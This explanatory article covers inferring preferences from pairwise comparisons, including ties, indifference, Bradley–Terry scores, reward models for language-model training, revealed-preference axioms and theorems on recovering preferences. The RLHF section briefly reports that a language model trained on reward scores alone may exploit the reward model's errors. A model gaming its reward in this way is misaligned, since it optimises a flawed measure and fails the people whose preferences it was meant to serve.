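# Inferring human preferences from pairwise comparisons with ties, indifference and inconsistency

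## What is being inferred, and from what data?

Preference inference means trying to work out what a person prefers, and by how much, from a record of their choices. In its simplest form, the person sees two options at a time and picks the better one. Economists have tried to infer preferences from choices since at least 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference in terms of choice and drop all reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Statisticians have fitted scores to paired comparisons since the 1950s. AI developers now do the same to train language models to give answers that people like.

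### One reader, three answers

Nadia asks how to get a wine stain out of a carpet and receives three answers, A, B and C. She finds A better than both B and C. B and C give the same advice in slightly different words, and she finds them equally good.

We can write Nadia's preferences as a list of ordered pairs, where (X, Y) means that X is at least as good as Y for her. Her list has seven entries: (A, B), (A, C), (B, C), (C, B), and also (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C), since any answer is at least as good as itself. This list is her *preference relation*, which an observer of her choices hopes to recover.

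The other basic notions depend on which pairs are on the list. Nadia has a *strict preference* for A over B, because (A, B) is on the list and (B, A) is not. She has an *indifference* between B and C, because (B, C) and (C, B) are both on it. Another reader might have neither entry, perhaps because B is clearer, C is more thorough, and he cannot weigh clarity against thoroughness. This is *indecision*, in which he neither ranks one answer above the other nor regards them as equally good. Indifference and indecision can look the same in choice data, even though indifference puts both pairs on the list and indecision puts neither.

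A preference relation is *complete* if, for any two options, at least one of the two possible entries is on the list, so a single case of indecision makes it incomplete. It is *transitive* if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is also at least as good as Z. Nadia's relation has both properties, but a person's preferences need not have either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows that she likes one of five objects best and has no need to compare the other four.

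Numbers are more convenient than long lists, which can need 10,000 entries for a hundred answers. A *utility function* gives every option a number, with larger numbers for better options and equal numbers for equally good ones. One way to build Nadia's is to count, for each answer, how many of the three it is at least as good as. That gives A a 3 and B and C a 2 each. This method works for any finite set of options if the relation is complete and transitive. If either property is missing, no method works. If someone strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the number for A would have to be larger than itself. Indecision can't be represented either, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger, which leaves no way to show "undecided".

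### How much better?

Nadia's numbers could also be 1000, 5 and 5, since they lead back to the same list. Economists call utility *ordinal* when only the order of the numbers has meaning, so any change that keeps the order is harmless. With *cardinal* utility, the differences matter too. Another reader, Tom, prefers A to B and B to C. As ordinal utilities, 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe him equally well. As cardinal utilities they conflict, because the step from B up to A is the same size as the step from C up to B in the first set, but 98 times as big in the second. On the usual kind of cardinal scale, only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

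Tom's choice of A over B doesn't by itself show how much he prefers A. Economists have traditionally measured the strength of preferences by offering gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose Tom is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability 0.7 and C otherwise. If he values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, then B's utility must lie 70% of the way from C's to A's. The other method is to ask Tom to choose between A and B repeatedly, and to treat a more lopsided split in his choices as a sign of a bigger difference in utility. Statistical models of comparisons use this second method, which needs its own assumption about how choice frequencies relate to utility differences.

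### Four kinds of record

How much an observer can learn depends heavily on which answers the person may give.

The simplest data record one *forced choice* per pair, where the person must pick exactly one option. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) study this setting in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* and are careful about what they infer from it. If Nadia chooses in line with her preferences, her choice shows only that the option she picks is at least as good to her as the other. Suppose she strictly prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C. She picks A from the first pair and, because she must pick something, B from the second. Both choices are recorded in the same form, so the data don't distinguish her strict preference from her indifference.

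Asking one person the same question repeatedly gives a frequency, such as A in 18 rounds out of 20. In the version of their model that allows for mistakes, Chambers and colleagues assume that a person picks the strictly better option more than half the time, but they assume nothing about pairs between which the person is indifferent. This is sensible, because an indifferent person might choose each option about half the time, but she might also pick whichever one is on the left every time. A frequency can also come from asking many people once each, and then it describes the group. In that case, 90% could mean that everyone picks A nine times in ten, or that nine people in ten always pick it.

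A "tie" button lets people decline to choose, and what it records depends on its label. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People could mark one clip as better, mark the two as equally good, or report that they were unable to compare them. The researchers counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "unable to compare" answers. Studies rarely separate these two responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions on a five-point scale. The midpoint was "about the same", and 148 of 821 judgments landed there. Some of those people may have seen two equally good answers, and others may have been undecided or have missed a difference.

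People also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of ties among annotators (people paid or asked to compare outputs) ranged from 0% for one person to 25.7% for another. Five annotators judged the same 120 pairs of model-written answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and in 63% of the pairs on which they differed, the disagreement was between a tie and a definite pick. When two annotators both picked a side, they mostly agreed on which.

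Finally, the person may be free to select several options. The natural interpretation, which *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) takes from the economist David Kreps, is that someone who selects both x and y would be happy with either. From a menu of B, C and a worse answer D, Nadia would select B and C, and that one response shows that she is indifferent between them and strictly prefers each to D. This interpretation requires her to select *all* of her best options, and a person in a hurry may stop at one. Participants in *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a current AI dataset about how robots should behave around people, select one or more actions that they consider most appropriate in each scenario.

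### From choices to scores

The standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. Every option X has a score r(X), and the probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))).

Two derivations make the formula above seem less arbitrary. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts by giving each option a positive "strength" and letting A win with probability equal to A's share of the sum of the two strengths. With strengths of 9 and 1, A wins 90% of the time. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, then dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength, gives the formula. The other derivation is psychological. It adds a separate random error to the utility of each option and assumes that the person picks the option with the larger total. *AI Alignment From Social Choice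 Perspectives* (2026) notes that the result is again Bradley–Terry if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape. The S-shaped curve that turns a difference in score into a probability is the model's *link function*, and other error shapes would give other curves.

The formula implies that the difference in scores equals the *log odds* of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of picking A and the probability of picking B. A 60% preference has odds of 1.5 and log odds of 0.41. For 90% the odds are 9 and the log odds 2.20, and for 99% they are 99 and 4.60. Moving from 90% to 99% therefore adds more to the score difference (2.40) than moving from 60% to 90% (1.79). Estimates of large differences depend on how often people pick the lower-scored option, which is rare, so a few careless clicks can shrink them a lot. Christiano and colleagues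 allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95% however far apart the scores are.

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between scores, and so the probabilities, unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point, and a score of 3.1 means nothing on its own. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a survey with the same title as Lambert's book), say that only score differences are *identified*, meaning that the data could determine them.

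Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If Nadia picks A over B in nine rounds out of ten, and those are all the data, the best-fitting gap is 2.20, because at that gap the model predicts she picks A 90% of the time. If she picks A all ten times, there is no best gap, because a larger one always fits slightly better. The same problem arises when each pair gets only one forced choice and no other comparisons limit the gap, because each pair then has a perfect record of one out of one.

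### Training a language model on the scores

A *reward model* is a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network computes the scores. Developers take a trained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, feed it a prompt together with an answer, and adjust it until the answers annotators picked tend to score higher than those they rejected. Using a reward model to train another model is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, and the team fitted a reward model to the results. Finally, the language model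 wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, training on the score alone may lead the language model to exploit the reward model's errors instead of getting better.

A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the method as a simplification of the older pipeline, but it still depends on the comparisons, so any ambiguity in them remains. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method captured the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

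### What gets in the way

A choice does not reveal whether the rejected option was equally good. Complete indifference between all options is compatible with any set of forced choices, as Chambers and colleagues point out, so an observer has to rule it out by assumption or collect other data. Forced choices can also distort group decisions, as in Gerasimou's example of a community that must choose between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each must name one project, Basel and Cora may both happen to name the playground, which then wins two to one although nobody prefers it and Anna likes it less. Indifference was common in an experiment by Gerasimou, in which 138 people selected as many items as they liked from 50 menus of gift cards. A preference relation fitted the choices of 100 of them reasonably well, and 83% of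 those relations included at least one indifference.

People also change their answers when asked again. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came back after three days and judged 75 of their earlier pairs again, with their old answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the other 24 answers may have moved to "about the same" rather than switched sides, and ten people is a small sample. The Bradley–Terry model needs this kind of variation, because someone who always gave the same answers would reveal only the order of the options, not the distances between them. But a changed answer may come from the options being close in value, a lapse of attention or a real change of mind, and only the first reflects those distances.

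Preference data can also contain contradictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that these data are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Pooling their judgments can produce a *cycle*, a chain of preferences that returns to its start, even when each person is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function fits that majority pattern. The Bradley–Terry model still gives all three answers equal scores, as it would if three people saw no difference between the answers and split their choices evenly.

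## When can a set of choices be explained by one ranking?

Nadia compares three new answers in pairs and picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If each pick expressed a strict preference, no utility function could fit them. But an observer may still be able to *rationalise* the picks, which means finding a preference relation or utility function under which every observed choice was a best choice. If Nadia finds the three answers equally good, each answer she picked was at least as good as the alternative, so her picks are consistent.

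Indifference between all the options can explain any set of forced choices, and Chambers and colleagues warn about this excuse. Shopping data have the same problem. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a utility function that gives every basket of goods the same number rationalises any set of purchases. To test anything, an observer has to assume that at least some choices reveal a strict preference.

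### Ruling out indifference

The simplest assumption is that the person is never indifferent, so every forced choice reveals a strict preference. One ranking then fits all the choices if and only if they contain no cycle. We already know that a cycle rules out a ranking. If there is no cycle, we can build a ranking as follows. We start at any option, move to one that beat it, then to one that beat that, and so on. With finitely many options and no cycle, we must reach an option that nothing beat. We put that option at the top, remove it from the set, and repeat with the rest. The resulting ranking agrees with every choice.

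Someone who answers the same question differently on two occasions produces a cycle of length two. The assumption is also strong, because participants in Gerasimou's gift-card experiment often seemed to be indifferent.

### When more is better

Economists usually study baskets of goods bought at known prices and assume instead that more is better, which allows indifference. Suppose Nadia buys basket x when basket y costs less. She could have bought y plus a little extra of everything, which would have been better than y. She chose x instead, so x must be strictly better than y. If y costs the same as x, she has no money left for extras, so her choice shows only that x is at least as good as y. The notation x R y means that y cost no more than x when she bought x, and x S y means that y cost strictly less.

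Samuelson's *weak axiom* of 1938 forbids a person to reveal a preference in both directions between two different baskets:

if x R y and x ≠ y, then not y R x.

This condition covers only two baskets at a time, so a cycle of three can slip through. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to cycles of any length with the *strong axiom*:

there is no chain of different baskets with x1 R x2 R … R xK R x1.

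Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain. Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967 and worked with a finite list of purchases. Hal Varian later gave Afriat's condition its current name, the *generalised axiom*:

there is no chain with x1 R x2 R … R xK and xK S x1.

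The strong and generalised axioms differ in how they treat indifference. Suppose Nadia faces the same prices twice and buys two different baskets that cost the same. Each basket is revealed at least as good as the other, which violates the weak and strong axioms. The generalised axiom allows this, because she may like the baskets equally. A cycle violates the generalised axiom only if at least one link is strict.

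The following choices fail all three. On Monday apples cost €3 a kilo and pears €2, and Nadia spends €3 on a kilo of apples. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends €3 on a kilo of pears. On Monday she could have bought a kilo of pears and a third of a kilo of apples for the same money, so she strictly prefers a kilo of apples to a kilo of pears. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's choice implies that she strictly prefers the kilo of pears.

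The argument works only if she can spend the leftover euro on something she values. Dziewulski and colleagues use the same prices to show what happens if the shop sells only whole kilos. On either day, €3 then buys a kilo of apples, a kilo of pears or nothing, so someone who likes the two fruits equally could pick either without contradicting herself. Comparisons of chatbot answers are like the whole kilos, because choosing one answer over another leaves no money to spend on something else.

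### Why Afriat's condition is enough

Someone who maximises utility, and for whom more is better, must satisfy the generalised axiom. Afriat proved the converse, that any finite list of purchases that satisfies the axiom can be rationalised by a utility function in which more is better.

The proof builds the function from the purchases. In a second version of the example, Monday is unchanged, but on Tuesday apples cost €4 a kilo and pears cost €3. Nadia again spends €3 on a kilo of pears that Tuesday. She couldn't have afforded a kilo of apples with that €3, so the only revealed preference is for apples over pears, and there is no cycle.

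Now give each purchase a utility and each day a "value of an extra euro". Together these set a ceiling on the utility of any other basket: the utility of what she bought that day, plus the value of an extra euro times the extra cost of the other basket. Let the kilo of apples have utility 0, and let an extra euro on Monday be worth 1. Pears were €1 cheaper than apples on Monday, so Monday's ceiling for them is -1, and we can give them exactly that. On Tuesday apples were €1 dearer than pears. If an extra euro on Tuesday is also worth 1, Tuesday's ceiling for apples is 0, which agrees with the utility they already have. The utility of a basket with a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears is the lower of its two ceilings:

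U(a, b) = min{3a + 2b - 3, 4a + 3b - 4}.

Every basket she could afford on Monday costs at most €3, so its first term is at most 0, and the apples reach 0. Every basket she could afford on Tuesday has a second term of at most -1, and the pears reach -1. Both purchases were therefore best choices. The function also rises with the amount of either fruit.

For a longer list, Dziewulski and colleagues start with the baskets that no other purchase beats and work downwards. At each lower level, they choose a utility low enough to stay within the ceilings set by the better baskets. They also choose a value of an extra euro high enough that the new ceilings don't fall below the utilities already given to those better baskets. Baskets that form a cycle must get equal utilities, which is possible only if, at each purchase, none of the others was strictly cheaper than the one she bought. The generalised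 axiom guarantees this.

A ranking can also be tested without prices. If a person selects every option she considers best, any option she leaves out is strictly worse than those she selects. Marcel Richter proved in 1966 that one ranking fits such selections exactly when they contain no cycle with a strict link, which is also Afriat's condition.

### How far from consistent?

All these tests are pass or fail, and a single inconsistency is enough to fail. Several measures are designed to separate small lapses from extensive inconsistency.

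Houtman and Maks (1985) count the fewest choices that an observer must delete to make the rest consistent. For Nadia's original two fruit purchases, that number is one. For forced choices, this is close to finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, which Chambers and colleagues turn into an estimator based on the Kemeny distance. The drawback is that every deleted choice counts the same, whether it was slightly or wildly inconsistent with the others.

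Afriat's *efficiency index* (1972) takes the size of the violation into account. It treats a purchase as evidence against another basket only if that basket cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent. Lowering e removes some of the revealed preferences, and the index is the largest e that removes all the violations. Nadia could have bought the other fruit for two thirds of what she paid on both days, so her index is 0.67. If the cheaper fruit had cost €2.90, her index would have been 0.97. We can think of the shortfall from 1 as the share of her money she wasted. She paid €6 for a kilo of each fruit, and she could have had the same fruit for €4 by swapping the days. One weakness of the index is that a single large violation can give a lower score than many small ones.

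Forced choices between answers involve no money, so the efficiency index doesn't apply. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith suggested in 1940 that one could count *circular triads* instead, groups of three options in which each beats one of the others. If a person compares every pair of n options once, and w is the number of wins for an option, then

number of circular triads = C(n,3) - the sum of C(w,2) over all options,

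where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. The first term counts all groups of three. In a group that isn't circular, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with w wins does this in C(w,2) groups, one for each pair of options that it beat, so subtracting these leaves the circular groups.

Suppose Tom compares four answers. He picks A over B and C, B over C and D, and C over D, but he picks D over A. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each. There are C(4,3) = 4 groups of three. A and B each beat both other answers in C(2,2) = 1 group, so those two groups aren't circular. The other two groups, ABD and ACD, are circular triads.

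Tom's two circular triads are the most that four options can produce, so his answers are as inconsistent as possible by this measure. Yet deleting one answer, D over A, leaves a consistent ranking of A, B, C, D. If his only slip had been to pick C over B instead, there would have been no circular triads, because the ranking A, C, B, D would fit all his answers. A slip between options that are far apart in the ranking therefore raises the count more than a slip between neighbours, which may not raise it at all.

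### Would a random chooser do as well?

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how likely random choices are to produce a good one. Someone who chooses at random between each pair of three answers can produce eight patterns, of which only two are circular, so her choices fit a single ranking 75% of the time. That chance falls to 37.5% with four answers and to about one in ten million with ten. This is why paired-comparison software from the University of Tübingen reports the number of circular triads expected from random choices alongside the observed number.

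Some ways of collecting comparisons rule out contradictions. Contractors working for Ouyang and colleagues ranked several outputs for each prompt, and pairwise comparisons taken from a single ranking never contradict each other. A dataset with only two answers per prompt, compared once, can't contain a cycle either. The absence of contradictions in such data is therefore no evidence of consistent preferences.

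Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, made the comparison with random choice a standard part of budget experiments. His method simulates people who pick a random point on each budget line. The share of them who violate the generalised axiom is the *power* of the test. If few random choosers violate the axiom, a real person's passing the test is little evidence that they choose by a single ranking.

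Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran one of the larger experiments of this kind, with 1,182 adults from a representative panel of Dutch-speaking households. Each person made 25 decisions online, each time choosing how to divide points between a blue and a red account. The possible divisions lay on a line whose slope and position the computer drew at random. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the person a euro for every four points in the winning account.

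The participants' average efficiency index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 random choosers that Choi and colleagues simulated. About 23% of participants had no violations, while every simulated chooser had at least one. An average of 22.4 of the 25 choices were consistent with each other by the Houtman–Maks measure. So most participants were inconsistent in the strict sense, but they were much closer to consistency than random choosers.

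The same score can mean something very different in another experiment. In *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) applied Bronars's method to two earlier studies. In one, people divided money between themselves and a partner. In the other, they traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it.

| Experiment | People with a violation | Random choosers with a violation | Average index, people | Average index, random choosers |
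|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing money with a partner | 9% | 75% | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| Prize size against chance of winning | 44% | 91% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Dutch panel, 25 rounds | 77% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.66 |

An average of 0.88 is well above chance in the Dutch panel, but in the money-sharing experiment it is what random choosers get.

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, subtract the share of random choosers who pass from the share of real people who pass. Using the figures in the table, the difference is 66 percentage points for the money-sharing experiment, 47 for the gambles and 23 for the Dutch panel. This measure counts a person with one tiny violation as a failure, and 25 rounds give many chances for one, so the panel's low figure doesn't show that its members were close to random.

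Random choosers are also a rather easy benchmark to beat. Two budget lines can produce a contradiction only if they cross, and Andreoni and colleagues point out that a crossing is of little use if it lies where hardly anyone chooses. Random choosers will still choose there and fail, which makes the test look more demanding than it is for real people. One alternative is to build artificial participants by shuffling the choices real people made on each line. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, keep the random chooser but assume that a consumer behaves randomly until her choices provide enough evidence that she is approximately maximising utility.

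### Is a consistent ranking a ranking of what is good for someone?

Even if someone's choices pass a demanding consistency test, we can't infer her welfare from the ranking that fits them, as the economist Amartya Sen argued in "Rational Fools" (1977). People sometimes act out of commitment, for example when they keep a promise they would be better off breaking. If they do so consistently, the fitted utility function describes what they choose rather than what is good for them. Consistent habits cause the same problem. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will never produce a cycle, whatever she thinks of the answers.

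Sen also argued that inconsistency needn't be a mistake. In an example from 1993, a polite guest declines the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two. No single ranking of an apple and nothing explains both choices, but they make sense once we know she is being polite.

One reply is that a preference was only ever meant to summarise choices. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, write that "preferences essentially are choices", because a preference relation encodes what the person would pick from each pair. This view is coherent and is enough for predicting behaviour, but anyone who holds it concedes Sen's main point. Using the ranking to decide what would be good for a person requires a further argument.

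Choi and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for good decisions. Inconsistent choosers can lose money for nothing, as Nadia did with her fruit. In the Dutch data, a one-standard-deviation increase in the efficiency index was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. This suggests that the index reflects some skill at making decisions, but wealth is not the same as welfare, and a correlation can't show that the fitted rankings are the right ones.

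They also show how an extra standard can identify bad choices that a consistency test would miss. A person who puts all her points in the blue account every time gets a perfect consistency score, and 29 participants came close to doing this. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so swapping their colours shouldn't matter, and putting more points in the account where they are more expensive is hard to defend. The researchers therefore added a copy of each person's choices with the accounts swapped and recalculated the index. The average fell from 0.88 to 0.73. This check works because everyone can agree on what a bad choice is in that experiment, which is rarely possible when people compare two pieces of writing.

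A more cautious approach counts x as better than y for a person only if she never picks y when x is available. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* notes that such a relation can leave some options unranked. For example, it would not determine whether Sen's guest is better off with an apple or without one.

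## Do choices between enough different pairs determine the whole preference?

Under some conditions, choices between enough different pairs can determine the whole preference relation, including the indifferences, even though complete indifference fits any number of forced choices. This is possible when the options form a continuum, because an observer can then learn about one pair from choices between similar pairs.

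Suppose we want to find Tom's ideal room temperature, which is somewhere from 15°C to 25°C. We know that he prefers whichever option is closer to his ideal, but we don't know that his ideal is 21°C. First we offer him 20°C or 22°C. He is indifferent, but he has to pick one and takes 22°C, so we conclude that his ideal is at least 21°C. Then we offer 20.1°C or 22°C. He picks 20.1°C, so his ideal is at most 21.05°C. More choices narrow the range further, and in the limit we learn that his ideal is 21°C and that he is therefore indifferent between 20°C and 22°C, even though he never reported indifference.

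Chambers and colleagues prove that this works for many other kinds of preference. They assume the preference is complete, which excludes indecision, and continuous, which means a strict preference survives any small enough change to the two options. The preference need not be transitive.

### What the observer has to assume

The main assumption is *local strictness*. If x is at least as good as y, there are options x' and y', as close to x and y as we like, such that x' is strictly better than y'. This allows someone to be indifferent between two options, but not if she is also indifferent between all the options close to them. Tom's preferences satisfy the assumption. He is indifferent between 20°C and 22°C, but he strictly prefers 20.1°C, and even 20.01°C, to 22°C. Someone who finds all temperatures from 20°C to 22°C equally good violates it, because small changes to 20.5°C and 21.5°C leave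 her indifferent between them.

The comparisons must also be *exhaustive*, meaning that the options offered eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and that the observer eventually compares every pair of options she uses. We could do this by adding one temperature at a time, always filling the gaps, and comparing each new one with all the earlier ones.

Finally, the observer needs a *closed* class of candidate preferences, which means that if a sequence of candidates converges, its limit is also a candidate. To define convergence, we can draw a preference over temperatures as a region in a square, where the point (x, y) is in the region if x is at least as good as y. Two preferences are close if every point in either region is near a point in the other. The candidates for Tom form a closed class because any converging sequence of ideal temperatures between 15°C and 25°C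 has a limit in that range.

### Why only one candidate survives

Local strictness matters because two different locally strict preferences can't both fit all the answers to an exhaustive set of comparisons (Chambers and colleagues, Lemma 1).

Suppose we are unsure whether Tom's ideal temperature is 21°C or 22°C. He would be indifferent between 20°C and 22°C if his ideal were 21°C, but would strictly prefer 22°C if that were his ideal. Both candidate preferences are therefore consistent with him picking 22°C. But local strictness guarantees a similar pair, such as 20.1°C and 22°C, from which he would strictly prefer the cooler option if his ideal were 21°C. By continuity, the two candidates also disagree strictly about every pair close enough to that one. An exhaustive set of comparisons must include such a pair, and Tom's choice from it rules out one of the candidates.

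Theorem 1 follows from this. Suppose that after any number of comparisons, at least one candidate preference in the observer's closed class rationalises all the choices so far. Then whichever rationalising candidate she selects at each stage, her selections converge to the same preference.

To prove it, let P(n) be the set of candidates that fit the first n choices. A new choice can remove candidates from this set but never add any. The sets never become empty, and because the class is closed and the space of all continuous relations is compact, they have at least one member in common. By Lemma 1 they can't have two, so the sets shrink to one preference.

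The theorem doesn't assume that Tom has a true preference. If some candidate always fits his choices, he chooses as if he had the limiting preference. If he has a true preference and it belongs to the class, it is the limit.

### Perfect fits that converge to the wrong preference

Closedness sounds like a technicality, but a simple example from Chambers and colleagues shows what goes wrong without it. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the person always prefers the larger number. The observer never offers exactly 0, and she allows every locally strict preference as a candidate. One of these candidates, for each whole number k from 2 upwards, has the utility function

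u(x) = 1 - kx if x ≤ 1/k, and u(x) = (kx - 1)/(k - 1) if x > 1/k.

This utility is 1 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1/k, and rises back to 1 at x = 1. If the smallest number offered so far is 0.02, the candidate with k = 50 fits every choice because its utility increases between x = 0.02 and x = 1. Yet it makes 0 as good as 1 and better than everything in between. When the observer offers smaller numbers, she can keep a perfect fit by switching to a larger k.

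As k grows, the drop gets steeper and closer to 0. It still passes through every level of utility between 1 and 0, so for any option y there is an option within 1/k of 0 that is exactly as good as y. In the limit, 0 is as good as every other option, although the person likes it least. The limit isn't locally strict, since 0 is as good as 1 but no option near 0 is strictly better than an option near 1. The class is therefore not closed, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

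Offering 0 as well would not solve the problem. For each set of options the observer has used, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Supplement to "Recovering Preferences from Finite Data"*, construct a utility function that ranks those options as the true preference does, and so fits all the choices, but has a high peak and a deep trough between each option and the next. As the options fill the interval, every number has peaks and troughs close by, so the preferences these functions represent converge to complete indifference, whatever the true preference is.

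If the observer had the answers to the whole infinite set of comparisons, only the true preference would fit them. After any finite number of comparisons, though, there is still a preference that fits every answer but may be badly wrong. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) call this contrast "a sort of discontinuity".

We can solve this by excluding such erratic candidates. For baskets of goods, we can assume that more of every good is strictly better, which rules out the peaks and troughs because they would sometimes make having more of every good worse. Chambers and colleagues combine this assumption with a weak form of transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, y is strictly better than z, and z is at least as good as w, then x is at least as good as w. The preferences that satisfy both assumptions form a closed class, and all of them are locally strict.

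Ordinary transitivity would not be enough, because a sequence of transitive preferences can converge to one that is not transitive. Birgit Grodal gave an example in 1974 in which separate indifference curves squeeze together until they meet at one basket. That basket is then as good as several others, even though some of those are better than others. An observer who wants a transitive limit can add a restriction, for example that each extra unit of a good raises utility by an amount between two fixed bounds.

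The class of preferences can be broader than the theory the observer wants to test. Suppose she wants to know whether Tom values gambles at their expected utility. She can allow preferences that violate expected utility, and if Tom's preference satisfies it, her estimates will converge to a preference that also satisfies it.

But she does need to know that some options are better than others for everyone. Chambers and colleagues point out that this assumption is unreasonable when people choose among objects such as school places and disagree about which is best. The same problem arises with chatbot answers, since a longer or more detailed answer isn't always better. Developers who fit a neural network to comparisons also restrict the class of candidate preferences, but they have no comparable reason to think that an annotator's preference belongs to that class.

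### Allowing for mistakes

People don't always choose in line with their preferences, so there may be no candidate preference that fits every choice. Chambers and colleagues therefore use their model with mistakes, in which the person picks the strictly better option more than half the time. The observer draws pairs at random, and the probability of a mistake can differ from pair to pair.

The observer then uses the *Kemeny-minimising estimator*, the candidate that contradicts the smallest share of the choices. Suppose Tom picks 19°C over 17°C, and 21°C over each of 20°C, 22°C and 23°C. He then picks 24°C over 22°C by mistake. Any ideal temperature between 20.5°C and 21.5°C contradicts only the last choice, and every other ideal contradicts at least two, so the estimate lies in that range.

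Theorem 2 states that this estimator converges to the true preference, meaning that as the number of comparisons grows, the probability that the estimate lies within any given distance of the truth approaches 1. This happens because the true preference contradicts fewer choices on average than any other preference. If Tom picks the better option 90% of the time, his true preference contradicts 10% of his choices. A preference that ranks 5% of the pairs the opposite way contradicts 90% of his choices on those pairs and 10% on the rest, or 14% overall.

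The observer doesn't need to know how often Tom makes mistakes or on which pairs, whereas the Bradley–Terry model needs a link function that specifies this. She also doesn't need to repeat any questions, because mistakes average out over similar pairs. But on every pair where Tom has a strict preference, he must pick the option he prefers more often than not. If an annotator usually picks the longer of two answers even when she prefers the shorter one, collecting more of her choices won't correct the error.

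*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes a similar approach for reward models. A developer who only wants to select the best of several answers needs their order, not the exact choice probabilities, so she can fit the reward model by maximising its agreement with the annotators.

The usual Bradley–Terry training is meant to recover those probabilities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that it does, given unlimited data, if some set of scores can reproduce them, but this guarantee covers only the pairs that people compare. Chambers and colleagues' guarantee also covers other pairs because they assume continuous preferences and offer people options close to every possible one.

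### How many comparisons are enough?

Theorem 3 gives an upper bound on the number of comparisons:

N(η, δ) = O((1/r(η)²) × ln(1/δ)).

Here η is the largest error we accept, measured as a distance between preferences, and δ is the largest probability we accept of exceeding that error. N(η, δ) is the number of comparisons that keeps within both limits, whichever candidate is the true preference. The O means the bound holds up to a constant factor, and ln is the natural logarithm.

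The remaining quantity, r(η), measures how hard it is to tell the true preference from a wrong one. For any true preference and any rival, we can calculate how much more often the person's choices agree with the truth than with the rival. This gap was 4 percentage points in Tom's case, and r(η) is the smallest such gap over all true preferences and all rivals at least η away from them. If Tom picked the better option only 60% of the time, his gap would fall from 4 points to 1. A fourfold fall in r(η) makes the bound 16 times larger, while reducing δ from 5% to 1% for greater confidence raises it by only about half.

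Greater precision can be cheap or very expensive. Suppose we know that Tom's ideal is between 17°C and 23°C, he picks the better option 90% of the time, and we draw temperatures evenly from the full range. Then r(η) is roughly proportional to η, so halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. For expected-utility preferences over gambles with d possible prizes, Chambers and colleagues obtain a bound that grows like

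1/η^(8(d-1) + 4k),

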